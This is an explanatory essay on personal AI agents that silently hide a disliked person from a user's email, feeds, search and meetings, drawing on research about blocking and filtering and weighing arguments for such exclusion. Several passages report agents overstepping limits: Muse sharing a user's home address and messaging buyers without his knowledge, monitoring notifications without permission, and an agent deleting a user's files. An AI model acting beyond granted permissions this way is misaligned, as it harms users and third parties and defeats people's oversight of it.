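# AI agents that hide disliked people from a user's email, feeds, search and meetings

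## What it means for an AI agent to remove a person from view

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user across accounts such as mail, calendar and social media, often without being prompted each time. People mostly want such agents for clerical work such as sorting messages, booking things and remembering what is due. But a user can also ask an agent that sorts messages to keep a particular person out of sight. People disagree about whether that is acceptable. No known study measures what happens when an agent does it, so the evidence has to come from related areas, mainly blocking on social media, the filtering of feeds, and psychological research on exclusion.

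Suppose Ana has fallen out with her friend Ben and now resents him, though he has never threatened or harassed her. She can't cut off contact with him because he works on her twelve-person team and sits on her building's residents' committee, so she gives her agent standing instructions to hide him. It should file his emails where she won't see them and leave out his part when it summarises threads that other people started. In her social feeds, it should skip his posts and other people's posts that mention or picture him. When she searches the web, her own files or her old photographs, it should remove the results in which he appears. It should decline optional meetings that he has accepted, propose times he can't make for meetings she calls, and cut his remarks from the meeting notes it prepares. She adds that Ben should not find out and that she doesn't want a list of what the agent has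 hidden.

Ana is the user, and Ben is the excluded person, the person the agent hides. Ana wants person-level filtering, which means hiding everything from or about a chosen person, rather than hiding a topic or a kind of content. Her last two conditions make this a silent removal, in which the agent hides a person without letting that person know, and sometimes without showing the user what it has hidden.

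The idea is older than the software. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded the MIT Media Lab, imagined the "Daily Me", a newspaper that a computer would assemble for a single reader. "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the TV series *Black Mirror*, applied the same selectiveness to people. Its characters have eye implants that let them block someone, after which each sees the other as a grey blur and hears only muffled noise. Ben would see no blur and would probably notice nothing unusual, at least for a while.

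### From muting an account to rearranging a calendar

Existing tools let users, rather than the platform, decide what they themselves see, which researchers call personal moderation. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide these tools into two types. Account-based tools act on everything an account posts, while content-based tools, such as word filters and "toxicity" sliders, act on individual posts regardless of who wrote them. Ana's request fits neither type well. It singles out a person, as account-based tools do, but much of the material about Ben comes from other people's accounts, and finding it requires examining content.

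Ways of removing a person from view can be ranked roughly by how much of that person disappears. The mildest is muting a single account, a platform setting that hides the account's posts from the user without telling its owner. On the social network Bluesky, according to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), muted posts disappear from the user's feed and notifications, but everyone else still sees them. A Bluesky user can also publish a list of accounts to mute, and anyone who subscribes to the list mutes them all. A mute is easy to get around, but only for the user who set it. *Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone who has muted an account can still visit its profile and read everything there.

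Blocking is a platform setting that stops two accounts from interacting and that the blocked person can often detect. According to Jhaver and colleagues, a mute changes what the user sees, while a block changes what the blocked person sees. Detection is less certain than people tend to assume. *Dissolving a Digital Relationship* (Yin, Chiang and Xiao, 2026) examined the block, unfriend and unfollow functions of the large platforms, including Instagram, WhatsApp and TikTok, and found that none directly notifies the person affected. That person has to infer it from a profile that won't open or a message that doesn't arrive, and after the milder actions, profiles and messages often still work.

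The next step up is to filter the person across all channels at once. For Ana, this would cover her work mail, the building's group chat and her feeds, including places that have no block button or where blocking a colleague would be a scandal. Ben's messages would still be delivered, but Ana wouldn't see them.

Even that leaves the places where an excluded person turns up indirectly, such as a forwarded message, a group photo or a search result. There is decent evidence that these matter to people. For *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 Facebook users who had run into upsetting content about a former partner. They came across it in the news feed, in a feature that resurfaces old posts, and in shared spaces such as event pages. Pinter writes in *The Conversation* that Facebook suggested the mother of an ex's new partner to one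 of these participants as a possible friend. Another was upset by an old photo from a beach holiday, although the ex wasn't in it. The researchers call this surrounding web of connections the "social periphery", and they cite earlier work in which 90 percent of people kept their online ties to an ex's friends and family after a breakup. Ana and Ben share ten other colleagues and a building full of neighbours. An agent that took her instruction seriously would also have to decide whether to hide a picture of the café where they used to have lunch.

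Inferred exclusion goes further, with the agent hiding someone the user never named because it predicts that the user would want this. Suppose Ana often leaves mail unread from a neighbour who tends to side with Ben on the committee, and the agent starts filing that mail away too. Ana would not find out, because of her own rule against lists.

In the most extreme step, the agent arranges the user's calendar so that the two don't meet. Unlike the earlier steps, which change what reaches Ana, this one changes where Ana is. It also affects people outside the quarrel, because the rest of the team gets meeting times that suit a dispute they may know nothing about.

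The ranking is loose and takes the user's side. The 30 people whom Yin and colleagues interviewed had their own ranking, which rose from dry replies through ghosting (stopping all replies without explanation) and muting to blocking. They put blocking at the top partly because it is visible and final. Filtering by an agent has no obvious place in their ranking, since it can remove more of a person than a block does while revealing less than a dry reply.

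### Personal agents in late 2026

The upper half of the scale needs software that can read a person's accounts and act on them unprompted. Four large companies now offer it. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that connects to and can control the user's email and calendar. OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which work in the background and, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, can schedule meetings. Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview in October. According to Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, it sends a morning briefing and then checks the connected accounts every few hours. Google's agent, first called Gemini Spark and now Tasks, became free in six countries on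 November 17. Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, promised deeper integration with Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Google's calendar.

Shao quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them use it on a given day.

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, explains that these products use the same language models as chatbots but run in a loop, which lets them act while the user is looking elsewhere. Its main example is Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him. Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from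 Robb's account. Robb, who had granted an "always allow" permission without understanding how far it went, knew nothing about this. The episode shows an agent dealing with another person in its user's name without the user's knowledge, although it didn't involve hiding anyone. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), an earlier Associated Press story, describes the office version, in which an agent could receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. Ben might then get a civil answer from Ana to a message she never saw.

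In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes letting AI agents sort his email. He uses Muse, dots and Duet together while he works out which he trusts most. Each gives him a morning summary of the main news and the important mail. In Muse he has also built a constantly updated checklist of the messages he needs to answer, so he doesn't have to open the inbox. He rejects every reply the agents draft because he wants to know what goes out under his name, but he lets them decide which messages deserve his attention. He jokes that anyone he hasn't answered should blame the agent. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he was comfortable relying on the agents.

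This is one enthusiast's account, and Siegler asks his agents to cut noise, not people. Still, his arrangement has most of what Ana's requires. He sees a list written by software and no longer compares it with the original, so he couldn't tell a correspondent who had been left out from one who hadn't written. There is less evidence for feeds and search. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Muse can open a browser and fill out forms, and that a dot has its own cloud computer and browser. Either could presumably mute an account or screen a page of results, but this is an inference from their general abilities, and it leaves aside whether the developers' rules would allow it.

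So the products show the capability. No figures are known for how often people use it against individuals.

### What an agent adds to the block button

The most obvious difference between a block and an agent is that an agent can hide someone across many services at once. A block works on one platform, so a user who wants to avoid someone everywhere has to repeat it on each. One of the women in Yin and colleagues' study had cut off a romantic partner on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat and WhatsApp. An agent works across accounts, so the user only has to ask once. Keverenge says dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins.

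An agent can also filter by meaning, while older filters match names and strings. Users of an ordinary word filter have to enter every variant of a term and guess future ones, a burden that *Take the Power Back* (2026) discusses in connection with hate speech on Instagram. A language model can often tell that "our friend on the third floor" is Ben, though it will sometimes get this wrong. It can rewrite messages as well as delete them. Heung and colleagues showed 23 disabled social media users mock-ups in which AI rephrased an abusive comment to make it less toxic. Ana's agent could similarly tell her that the budget deadline has moved to Thursday and leave out that the news came from Ben. This might be the most workable form of the arrangement, since she would still get the information without seeing Ben's name, but it would also give her a slightly false picture of who does what on her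 team.

Agents are meant to act without waiting for instructions, unlike a block button, which does nothing until someone picks a name. OpenAI's December 2, 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes dots that "learn what matters to you" and "find ways to help before you ask". Few people would object to help with its examples, an internet bill that has gone up and a television that has dropped in price. But an agent that ranks mail by importance is to some extent already ranking the senders, and it would be a small step for it to start hiding people it infers the user dislikes.

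The removal can also be invisible to both people. Ben gets no error message and finds no missing profile, and Ana, reading summaries, sees no gap where he used to be. This is part of the appeal, since it spares her a confrontation. *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* (2026), a study of people who send each other memes in private messages, found that most participants put up with unwanted content, in part because blocking a friend would damage the friendship. "I mean, they're still my friend—how am I supposed to block them?" one asked. Such social consequences discourage people from excluding others, and silent removal avoids most of them. Some people would probably exclude others more readily as a result, but nobody has tested this with agents.

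### Fear, relief and resentment

Ana could give the same instruction, word for word, if Ben had stalked her. But people's reasons for wanting someone removed from view differ a good deal, and an argument that justifies removal for one reason may not justify it for another.

Some people block others because they are afraid and want to be safe. Harassment and bullying are among the standard reasons for blocking in the research that Yin and colleagues review. Total invisibility serves this motive worse than any other, since a person in danger may need to know what the other is saying. Heung and colleagues, whose participants dealt with hate over their disabilities, recommend that filters stop removing hateful material outright and notify users of things like death threats.

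Others want relief from someone who is painful to see but not dangerous, such as an ex-partner or an estranged brother. Pinter and colleagues cite evidence that emotional distance and physical space predict a healthy recovery after a breakup. Yin and colleagues interviewed a woman who blocked a former partner because she kept checking for his updates and could tell it wasn't good for her. The worry is that hiding someone may be avoidance coping, psychologists' term for handling distress by staying away from its source, or from thoughts of it, instead of dealing with them.

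Ana's motive is resentment. She dislikes Ben and would rather not have him around, but she isn't in danger or grieving. People already cut each other off over annoying posting habits or disagreeable opinions. Political scientists call dislike of people on the opposing political side affective polarization. Resentment is harder to defend than fear or grief and is very likely a common motive, so Ana's case is a more useful test than a stalking case would be.

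The three may feel alike to Ben. Each can amount to ostracism, which means being ignored or excluded by others, and he may never learn which one applies. The user may not be sure either. Two women in Yin and colleagues' study who had cut off former partners admitted they had hoped the men would find another way to reach them.

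## How an agent finds and hides one person

Ana's agent would work in much the same way whatever her reasons for hiding Ben. It would have to get into her accounts, work out which addresses, handles and faces belong to him, spot him in whatever arrives, decide what to do with each item, and adjust when she reacts. No known product or study does all of this to a named individual, but engineers and researchers have built most of the parts and measured how well some of them work.

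### Getting into the accounts

An agent can only filter what it can read, so it first asks the user for permission. Users choose which apps Muse, Meta's AI agent, can connect to and whether it can send email or only read it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). They can also limit a permission to a single task, service or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A separate program called Sentinel checks each action Muse proposes, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Muse can also set up new connections itself to any service with a public API, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*.

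Meta designed these checks around actions such as sending an email or buying something, but an agent hides a person mostly by leaving things out. To drop Ben from Ana's morning summary, an agent only needs permission to read her mail, and it takes no outward action that would trigger a check. Moving his messages to another folder requires permission to change the mailbox, and declining a meeting sends a reply to the organizer, so both are more likely to prompt a request for approval. Meta promises users a complete record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, but its announcement doesn't specify whether that includes leaving a message out of a summary.

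Approval requests also stop working if there are too many of them. Axios reports that Meta's executives worried that people would approve requests reflexively, so Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones the user has already authorised. Grantham-Philips reports that Matt Robb gave Muse this kind of authorisation, an "always allow" permission, when he first let it into his Facebook Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. In Ana's case, one broad permission to manage her calendar could cover both a lunch she would happily skip and the meeting where her team settles its budget.

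It is also unclear how reliably agents stay within their permissions. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse monitored notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. Meta replied that the feature is entirely opt-in. Apple has since announced new controls on what agents can access on its computers. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that withdrawing access doesn't erase what an agent has already read. If Ana and Ben made up, she could disconnect the agent, but its developer might still hold a detailed file on him. Ben never agreed to any of this, and the agent has to read everything he writes to Ana to hide it from her.

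### Recognising Ben

Next the agent has to work out which records refer to Ben, a task computer scientists call entity resolution. Ben has a work address, probably a private one for committee business, a phone number, some social media handles and a face. Ana's contacts would link a few of these, and the agent could infer other links from email signatures, photo captions and the way people reply to each other. Little is publicly known about how commercial agents do this. Meta has said only that Muse learns about users and the people they deal with "based on public information and from what you've chosen to share", according to Grantham-Philips.

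If the agent fails to connect Ben with his private address, the committee mail he sends from it keeps arriving. If it confuses him with another Ben, say one in the finance department, that man's mail disappears too. Mixing up two people does more damage than misreading one message because it can remove everything the wrong person sends until somebody notices.

Direct appearances are easy to find once the agent has the right list of the person's addresses and accounts, because a simple rule can match the sender of every email and the author of every post. Finding indirect appearances takes a language model, and its inferences can go out of date. For example, "Ask our treasurer" refers to Ben only while he is the committee's treasurer. To find him in group photos, the agent would have to recognise his face or rely on captions and tags.

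Filtering by a model's judgement can let through what a simple rule would block. An experimental feature of Google's Discover feed, the list of recommended stories in the Chrome browser and the Google app, lets users adjust the feed in plain language. PC Gamer's *Google AI embarrasses itself when asked to perform the one simple task* describes an attempt to block all links from X. The tool promised fewer posts from X but added, "I can't guarantee you'll see none of something." A Reddit user who tried something similar reported seeing one story from X instead of the usual dozen, and said the tool needed constant reminding. As PC Gamer complains, ordinary blocklists have done this job for decades. The language model may not be the only cause, since the article also raises the possibility that Google was protecting a paying partner. Still, an agent working for Ana would do better to keep a fixed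 list of Ben's known addresses and handles, and to use the language model only for what the list can't catch.

### Dropping, delaying, rewriting

When the agent finds an item about Ben, it can drop the item, delay it, fold it into a summary or rewrite it without him. If the item is a meeting invitation, the agent can decline it. The choice matters most when the agent has made a mistake. A delayed email still arrives. A summary keeps the gist, and Ana can go back to the original if the agent has kept it. A rewritten message is harder to catch because nothing in it suggests that another version exists. Ana can't undo a declined invitation once the meeting has taken place.

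In *Why Can't AI Empty My Inbox?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes giving a tool called Cora control of the overrun address he uses for his newsletter. Cora leaves only messages that need a reply in the inbox and holds the rest for a twice-daily summary. After a four-day trip, he found 24 new emails waiting, all relevant. He found the tool "sometimes overzealous" because it filtered out some messages it should have left alone. This didn't bother him much, as he could find them in the summaries and nothing sent to that address was urgent. Ana has neither protection, because she has told her agent not to list what it hides and Ben writes to her about work.

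Deleting Ben's mail would be riskier still. Axios mentions Summer Yue of Meta, whose agent deleted files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email. That agent was OpenClaw, the open-source program on which Meta modelled Muse, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. An agent can instead hide Ben's mail by moving it to a folder that Ana never opens, so that it is still there if she needs it.

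### Filters that follow plain-language instructions

Several systems already detect and remove posts from social media feeds. *Bouncer* (Philipose, 2026) introduces a filter for X that the AI company Imbue released in April 2026 as a browser extension and an iPhone app. The user types a description of what to remove, which can be as loose as "arrogance" or "pessimism". The software watches the page for new posts, according to its documentation on GitHub, and a language model classifies them. Imbue uses Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an openly available model that Philipose describes as large enough to understand context and small enough to keep up with someone scrolling.

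Bouncer also changes what X itself sends. X's ranking system responds to what people look at, and a user can't look at posts that the filter has removed. According to Philipose, X begins to adapt the feed to this lack of interest after a day or two. If this works for people as well as for topics, hiding Ben's posts would lead X to stop sending them to Ana, and they might remain scarce even on a device without the filter. X might also show her less from people who post about similar things or often appear alongside him. Imbue has published no measurements of this effect and describes its speed inconsistently, promising results "within hours" in the extension's listing.

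Hiding a person is an advertised use of Bouncer, at least within X. Its Chrome Web Store listing includes the line "Filter by concept, person, emotion". Imbue didn't build it specifically to hide individuals, though. Philipose's examples are all moods and kinds of content, and the post presents Bouncer as a remedy for a feed designed to hold attention.

Bonsai takes a different approach. Instead of removing posts from a platform's feed, it builds a new feed on Bluesky from the user's description of what they want. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, divide the work into four stages:

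- **Planning:** a language model turns the description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, both of which the user can edit.
- **Sourcing:** the system collects recent posts from those accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds.
- **Curating:** a model that can handle both text and images scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's preferences, and the system discards any post that scores 0.
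- **Ranking:** the system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in whatever mix the user chooses.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter out or reduce something. To check quality, El Malki and colleagues had seven people judge 420 posts from 14 of the feeds. The judges rated 70 percent relevant and 16 percent not relevant, and said that 7 percent should have been excluded. The check covered only posts that Bonsai had let through, so it did not measure how many good posts the system had removed. Removing a good post is likely to be the more serious mistake for someone in Ana's position.

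El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai to filter content, and participants sometimes used it in nearly the opposite way from Ana, removing a topic but keeping the person. One followed researchers who also posted about politics, and was pleased to get their research without their opinions. Another felt uneasy about writing down which kinds of news to leave out, saying "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Someone who felt the same about typing a colleague's name might prefer an agent that worked out the name itself.

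People also find it hard to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview helps. They asked 400 people in the United States to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and qualities such as tone, while the other half wrote a second description using written guidance. Each participant rated the top 20 posts in two feeds, one built from their first description and the other from their interview or second description.

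Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the interview feed, 29 percent preferred the feed from their first description and 23 percent had no preference. They disliked 22 percent of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 28 percent in the other feed. Written guidance made no reliable difference. Some participants found that the detail added in the interview made their feed repetitive, or led to irrelevant posts because so little met their conditions.

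Popowski and colleagues told participants in advance that the system couldn't handle posts from specific people, because the study used a fixed set of posts and collected no data on who knew whom. They report that participants commonly asked for content from friends and family, and they consider this fairly easy to add. The data needed to show someone a friend's posts would also let the system hide them.

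When the researchers used a single prompt to filter and rank posts, a post that broke an explicit exclusion could still score well by meeting the user's other preferences. They therefore split the work into two passes and applied the exclusions first. If Ana's agent weighed "hide Ben" against "keep me informed about the budget" in a single score, it would let some of Ben's budget emails through. Ana might consider that a failure even if her manager didn't.

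The interview also helped shape the preferences it recorded. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some pasted them. If an agent asked Ana whether to hide Ben's friends as well, she might agree even though the idea had never occurred to her.

### Learning whom the user wants to avoid

An agent can keep learning about a user after the first instructions. Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and that users can tell it to forget specific things. So if Ana complained about Ben one evening, the agent could treat that as a lasting preference unless she remembered to retract it.

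Under Ana's rules, the agent would also get lopsided feedback. She sees and objects to any of Ben's posts that slip through, but she doesn't find out when the agent hides something harmless. If the agent learned from her reactions, it would keep getting reasons to hide more and almost none to hide less. A participant in the Bonsai study wanted to see how many posts the system had started with and what it had left out. A display like that would help to correct the imbalance, but Ana has refused that kind of list.

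With inferred exclusion, the agent has to predict whom the user wants hidden. The most relevant evidence comes from Bluesky, which is unusual in making blocks public. In *Who's Blocking Whom?*, Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,071,079 blocks by 219,487 users between June 1 and August 28, 2024, and more than 263 million follows, likes, reposts and replies. They counted only the first block they observed from one user to another, then tested whether activity over the previous seven days could predict which account a user would block.

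The two accounts had interacted directly in the week before the block in only 5.2 percent of cases. When they had, the contact usually went one way, from the person who was later blocked to the person who blocked them. Including pairs that had both interacted with the same third account raises the share to about 22 percent. That figure excludes third accounts in the most connected 1 percent, because a very popular account links people who otherwise have nothing to do with each other. With those accounts included, the share is 41 percent.

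The model did much better when it had a short list to choose from. For each block, Galbiati and colleagues listed the actual target with five other accounts linked to the same user, so random guessing would rank the target first 16.7 percent of the time. When the other five were chosen at random from accounts in recent direct contact with the user, the model ranked the target first in 72.4 percent of cases. This fell to 65.7 percent when the researchers chose five accounts that behaved like the target, and to 61.3 percent when the list could also include accounts linked only through a shared contact.

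These scores hold only when the target is among the candidates, which the researchers ensured in the test. In real use, an agent would have to choose candidates without knowing the target, and even the broadest of these rules would miss about 78 percent of future targets. Multiplying the remaining 22 percent by 61.3 percent suggests that the whole process would correctly anticipate around 13 percent of blocks. That estimate is generous, because a real list would contain far more than five wrong names.

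It is hard to say how this carries over to Ana. Many blocks on Bluesky involve people with no recent contact, while her agent would watch a small circle of people she knows and have years of her mail, including what she has written about them. That could make the task easier. But people put up with colleagues they dislike, and leaving an email unread is a weaker sign of hostility than blocking someone. No known study has tested such predictions on private mail.

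The strongest predictor of a block on Bluesky was the number of blocks the account had recently received from other people. In one comparison, a score based on that count alone, with no information about the potential blocker, ranked a pair of accounts that ended in a block above a pair that didn't about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Galbiati and colleagues point out that a high count may reflect bad behaviour, but may equally reflect visibility, controversy or a coordinated campaign.

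A tool that suggested blocks based on how many people had recently blocked an account could spread exclusion. Suppose it recommends blocking an account because 20 people recently did. Some users accept, the count rises, and the tool recommends the block to more users, even though the account's owner has done nothing new. Shared blocklists have drawn complaints of unfairness for similar reasons. Galbiati and colleagues studied prediction to understand how people behave and don't propose a product. They say that any tool built on such predictions should be opt-in, leave users in control and not treat past blocks as proof of harmful conduct.

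An agent that sees only Ana's accounts has no such count, but it might use her colleagues' behavior instead. If three of them have started leaving Ben off their threads, it could take that as a sign that he is unwelcome and hide him from Ana. A company that ran agents for millions of people could in principle count how often its users hid the same person. There is no evidence that any company does this, and Meta says each Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, out of reach of other people's agents.

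### What small error rates add up to

Nobody has measured the error rates of an agent that hides a person, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose Ana gets 120 emails, messages, posts, invitations and search results a day, and 3 of them concern Ben. Her agent hides 95 percent of the items about Ben and wrongly hides 1 percent of the rest, which most people would probably consider good filtering.

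On an average day, the agent hides 2.85 items about Ben and 1.17 unrelated items. So 29 percent of what it hides is a mistake, or about 427 items a year. The share is this high because only 3 items a day are about Ben, while the agent can make mistakes on the other 117. If only one item a day concerned him, more than half of what the agent hid would be unrelated to him. If it wrongly hid 1 unrelated item in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the share would fall to about 4 percent, or 43 items a year.

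The errors may not be spread evenly either. If most of them come from confusing Ben with his namesake in finance, the 427 items could include nearly everything that man sends. About 55 of Ben's own items would also still reach Ana each year, roughly one a week.

The filter also does harm when it works as instructed. If 1 in 100 of Ben's items is urgent, he accounts for about 11 urgent items a year, and the agent hides about 10 of them. A perfect filter would hide all 11. Ana could tell the agent to let urgent items through, but it would have to judge which ones are urgent. If it recognised nine out of ten, it would still hide about one urgent item a year.

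Such an exception also works only if the agent follows it. When Robb was selling another item, Muse seems to have suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less than his minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged to Grantham-Philips. Robb found out about his address when the buyer turned up, but Ana would probably not learn of a hidden email until a colleague asked why she hadn't replied.

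## The view that people may shut out whomever they choose

Suppose Ana knows what mistakes her agent will make and still wants it to hide Ben from her. On one view, she may do this because she decides whom she listens to and owes nobody an explanation, and using software to do it changes nothing important. People who hold this view can still think her choice is unkind or unwise.

### Attention, company and audience

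One argument starts from the premise that a person's attention is limited and belongs to that person, so other people may not demand it without some special claim. Ben, as a former friend, has no such claim on Ana, so she may ignore him. If she may ignore him herself, she may have an agent help her do it.

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Thorburn and two colleagues (2024) defend a related idea, that we should protect "attentional agency", by which they mean directing one's attention deliberately and in response to reasons. They have social media feeds in mind and don't discuss hiding individuals. In Ana's case, the premise most open to dispute is that Ben has no claim on her attention. Her employer pays for her attention during working hours, and some of it is meant for colleagues. Most defenders of the view could accept an exception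 for duties that come with a role and still say she may ignore Ben's holiday photos.

Another argument is that freedom of association must include a freedom to refuse company, since it would be worth little if people could join others but never stay away. Reading someone's posts and messages is a way of keeping company with them, so Ana may refuse to read Ben's. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that we have a right to avoid people we think badly of, "though not to parade the avoidance", because we have a right to choose our company. Silent removal meets Mill's condition better than a block does.

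But Ana and Ben didn't choose each other as colleagues or neighbours, and she isn't proposing to leave the team or the building. Freedom of association gives her a good reason to skip lunch with him, but a much weaker reason to cut his remarks from the notes of a meeting they both had to attend.

The argument about audiences is that Ben's right to speak forbids others to silence him but doesn't oblige anyone in particular to listen. When Ana's agent hides his posts, they stay online and everyone else can still read them, so she hasn't violated that right. A participant in a study by Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, took this position, saying "I don't want to take away somebody else's ability to talk" but not wanting to have to see what they said. The researchers connect this to legal scholarship on a right against compelled listening, though they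 note that such constitutional protections don't extend to private platforms.

This is probably the hardest of the arguments to dispute. It shows that Ana doesn't censor Ben, but it leaves open whether she wrongs him in some other way. Ben isn't entitled to an audience for his posts, but when he sends a question to Ana alone, he can reasonably expect an answer or some sign that none is coming.

The last of the four arguments is that people shouldn't have to read abuse in order to manage it. With most ordinary tools, somebody has to see a message before muting or reporting its sender. An agent can do the reading instead, so harassed people should be free to use one. In 2021 Intel demonstrated Bleep, a program that filters abuse out of voice chat in video games. Jhaver and colleagues describe a trans woman who welcomed it because she could filter out slurs instead of muting players one after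 another. Another person asked why users should have to do the filtering at all. A silent filter also doesn't show harassers that they've been blocked, which Rashed and Jahanbakhsh say some treat as a badge of honour.

Ben has never harassed Ana, so this argument doesn't directly cover her. Defenders of the view can extend it by pointing out that outsiders often can't tell who is being harassed, and that requiring proof would most burden the people who most need help. They would say it is safer to let everyone hide anyone without giving a reason. That is a good case for not interrogating users, but it doesn't make resentment as good a reason as fear, and it accepts that some people will use a tool meant for protection out of spite.

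### Taking the choice back from platforms

Platforms already decide whom Ana sees in her feeds, mostly by predicting what will keep her engaged. Lazar and colleagues object that this lets a few companies control what billions of people pay attention to. They also object that ranking systems learn from what people click on, which may differ from what those people would choose with good information, more options and more self-control. People who complain about outrage online still click on it. Ana may well linger on Ben's posts because they annoy her, and the platform could respond by showing her more of them.

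Ana seems to have a better claim than Meta to decide whether Ben appears in her feed, and an agent loyal to her would give her that choice. Lazar and colleagues propose agents that take instructions in plain language, gather material from many sites, explain their selections and let users correct them by talking to them. In an earlier paper, *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar called such agents "Attention Guardians".

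In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one party, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They regard today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and largely determine how people can deal with each other. They fear that most AI agents will likewise become "platform agents" that serve the companies running them. They would prefer "agent advocates" that act only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Such agents would let people decide what to attend to. Kapoor and colleagues concede that this could have some bad effects, but they think it is still worth shifting power away from platforms.

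Ana probably can't buy such an agent. Meta runs Muse on its own servers and also owns Facebook and Instagram. If she used Muse to hide Ben, the company that ranks her feeds would also learn whom she dislikes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that serves its users at first may later stop.

A bigger gap in the argument is that it compares Ana's claim with a platform's, but Ben has no more power over her attention than any other colleague. Even if Ana, not Meta, should choose what she sees, her choice may still be unfair to him. The argument also barely applies to her work email, where no platform has taken that choice from her by ranking messages for engagement.

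Lazar and colleagues also want agents to serve considered preferences, the ones a person would have with adequate information. An instruction Ana gave in a bad week may not reflect such a preference, and she makes that harder to find out by refusing to see what the agent hides. They answer the worry that such agents would trap people in filter bubbles by arguing that people can already stay in a bubble if they like and most don't, and that a user can tell an agent to include varied material. But if Ana asked for a wider range of opinions, she probably wouldn't mean that she wanted to hear from Ben.

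### Who wants this kind of control

The best survey evidence comes from Jhaver and Zhang's *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (2023). In late 2022, they asked 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. For each, participants rated their support for platform bans and for personal settings, then chose between the two.

| Type of content | Support a platform ban | Support personal settings | Choose personal settings over platform-wide moderation |
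|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violent content | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

Most people wanted both. When they had to choose, more people chose personal settings, but the margin of error is about three points, so only the result for sexually explicit content is clearly above half. The personal option also let people choose no moderation, so some of those who picked it may have wanted to see everything, which is nearly the opposite of what Ana wants.

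Participants who strongly supported free speech had about 2.7 times the odds of choosing personal settings for hate speech, compared with those who supported it less. The odds were 2.2 times as high for violent content and 2.0 times for sexually explicit content. Jhaver and Zhang infer that people don't see personal filtering as an attack on anyone's speech, which fits the argument about audiences. But the more participants thought a type of content influenced other people, the more they favoured platform-wide moderation. None of the questions was about hiding a chosen person, and people who would let a stranger filter out violent videos might not let a colleague filter out a colleague.

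Rashed and Jahanbakhsh studied people with more personal reasons for filtering, first interviewing 12 who had sensitivities such as phobias, trauma or grief after a miscarriage. They then built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that blurs, covers, redraws or rewrites the distressing parts of a post and leaves the rest alone. Fifteen people used it on their own Reddit feeds in sessions of about an hour. Several called it "self-care" because it didn't publicly penalise anyone. But they felt that reporting a post that upset them but broke no rules was unfair to its author.

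These users differ from Ana, who wants a person removed from view. One participant recovering from binge eating, for example, used the tool so that he could see his friends at dinner without seeing the food. Participants also wanted to know when the tool had changed something. DIY-MOD labels every altered post and lets users click through to the original, and participants considered the labels essential. One thought it would be psychologically unhealthy to feel in complete control, "because that's not how the real world works."

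The study *Take the Power Back* surveyed 40 activists in Germany who had been targets of hate speech on Instagram. It used the Delphi method, in which the same people answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's earlier answers. All 40 considered personal moderation important for comments, and 85 percent considered it important for direct messages. Search results were the only part of the app for which a majority didn't want it.

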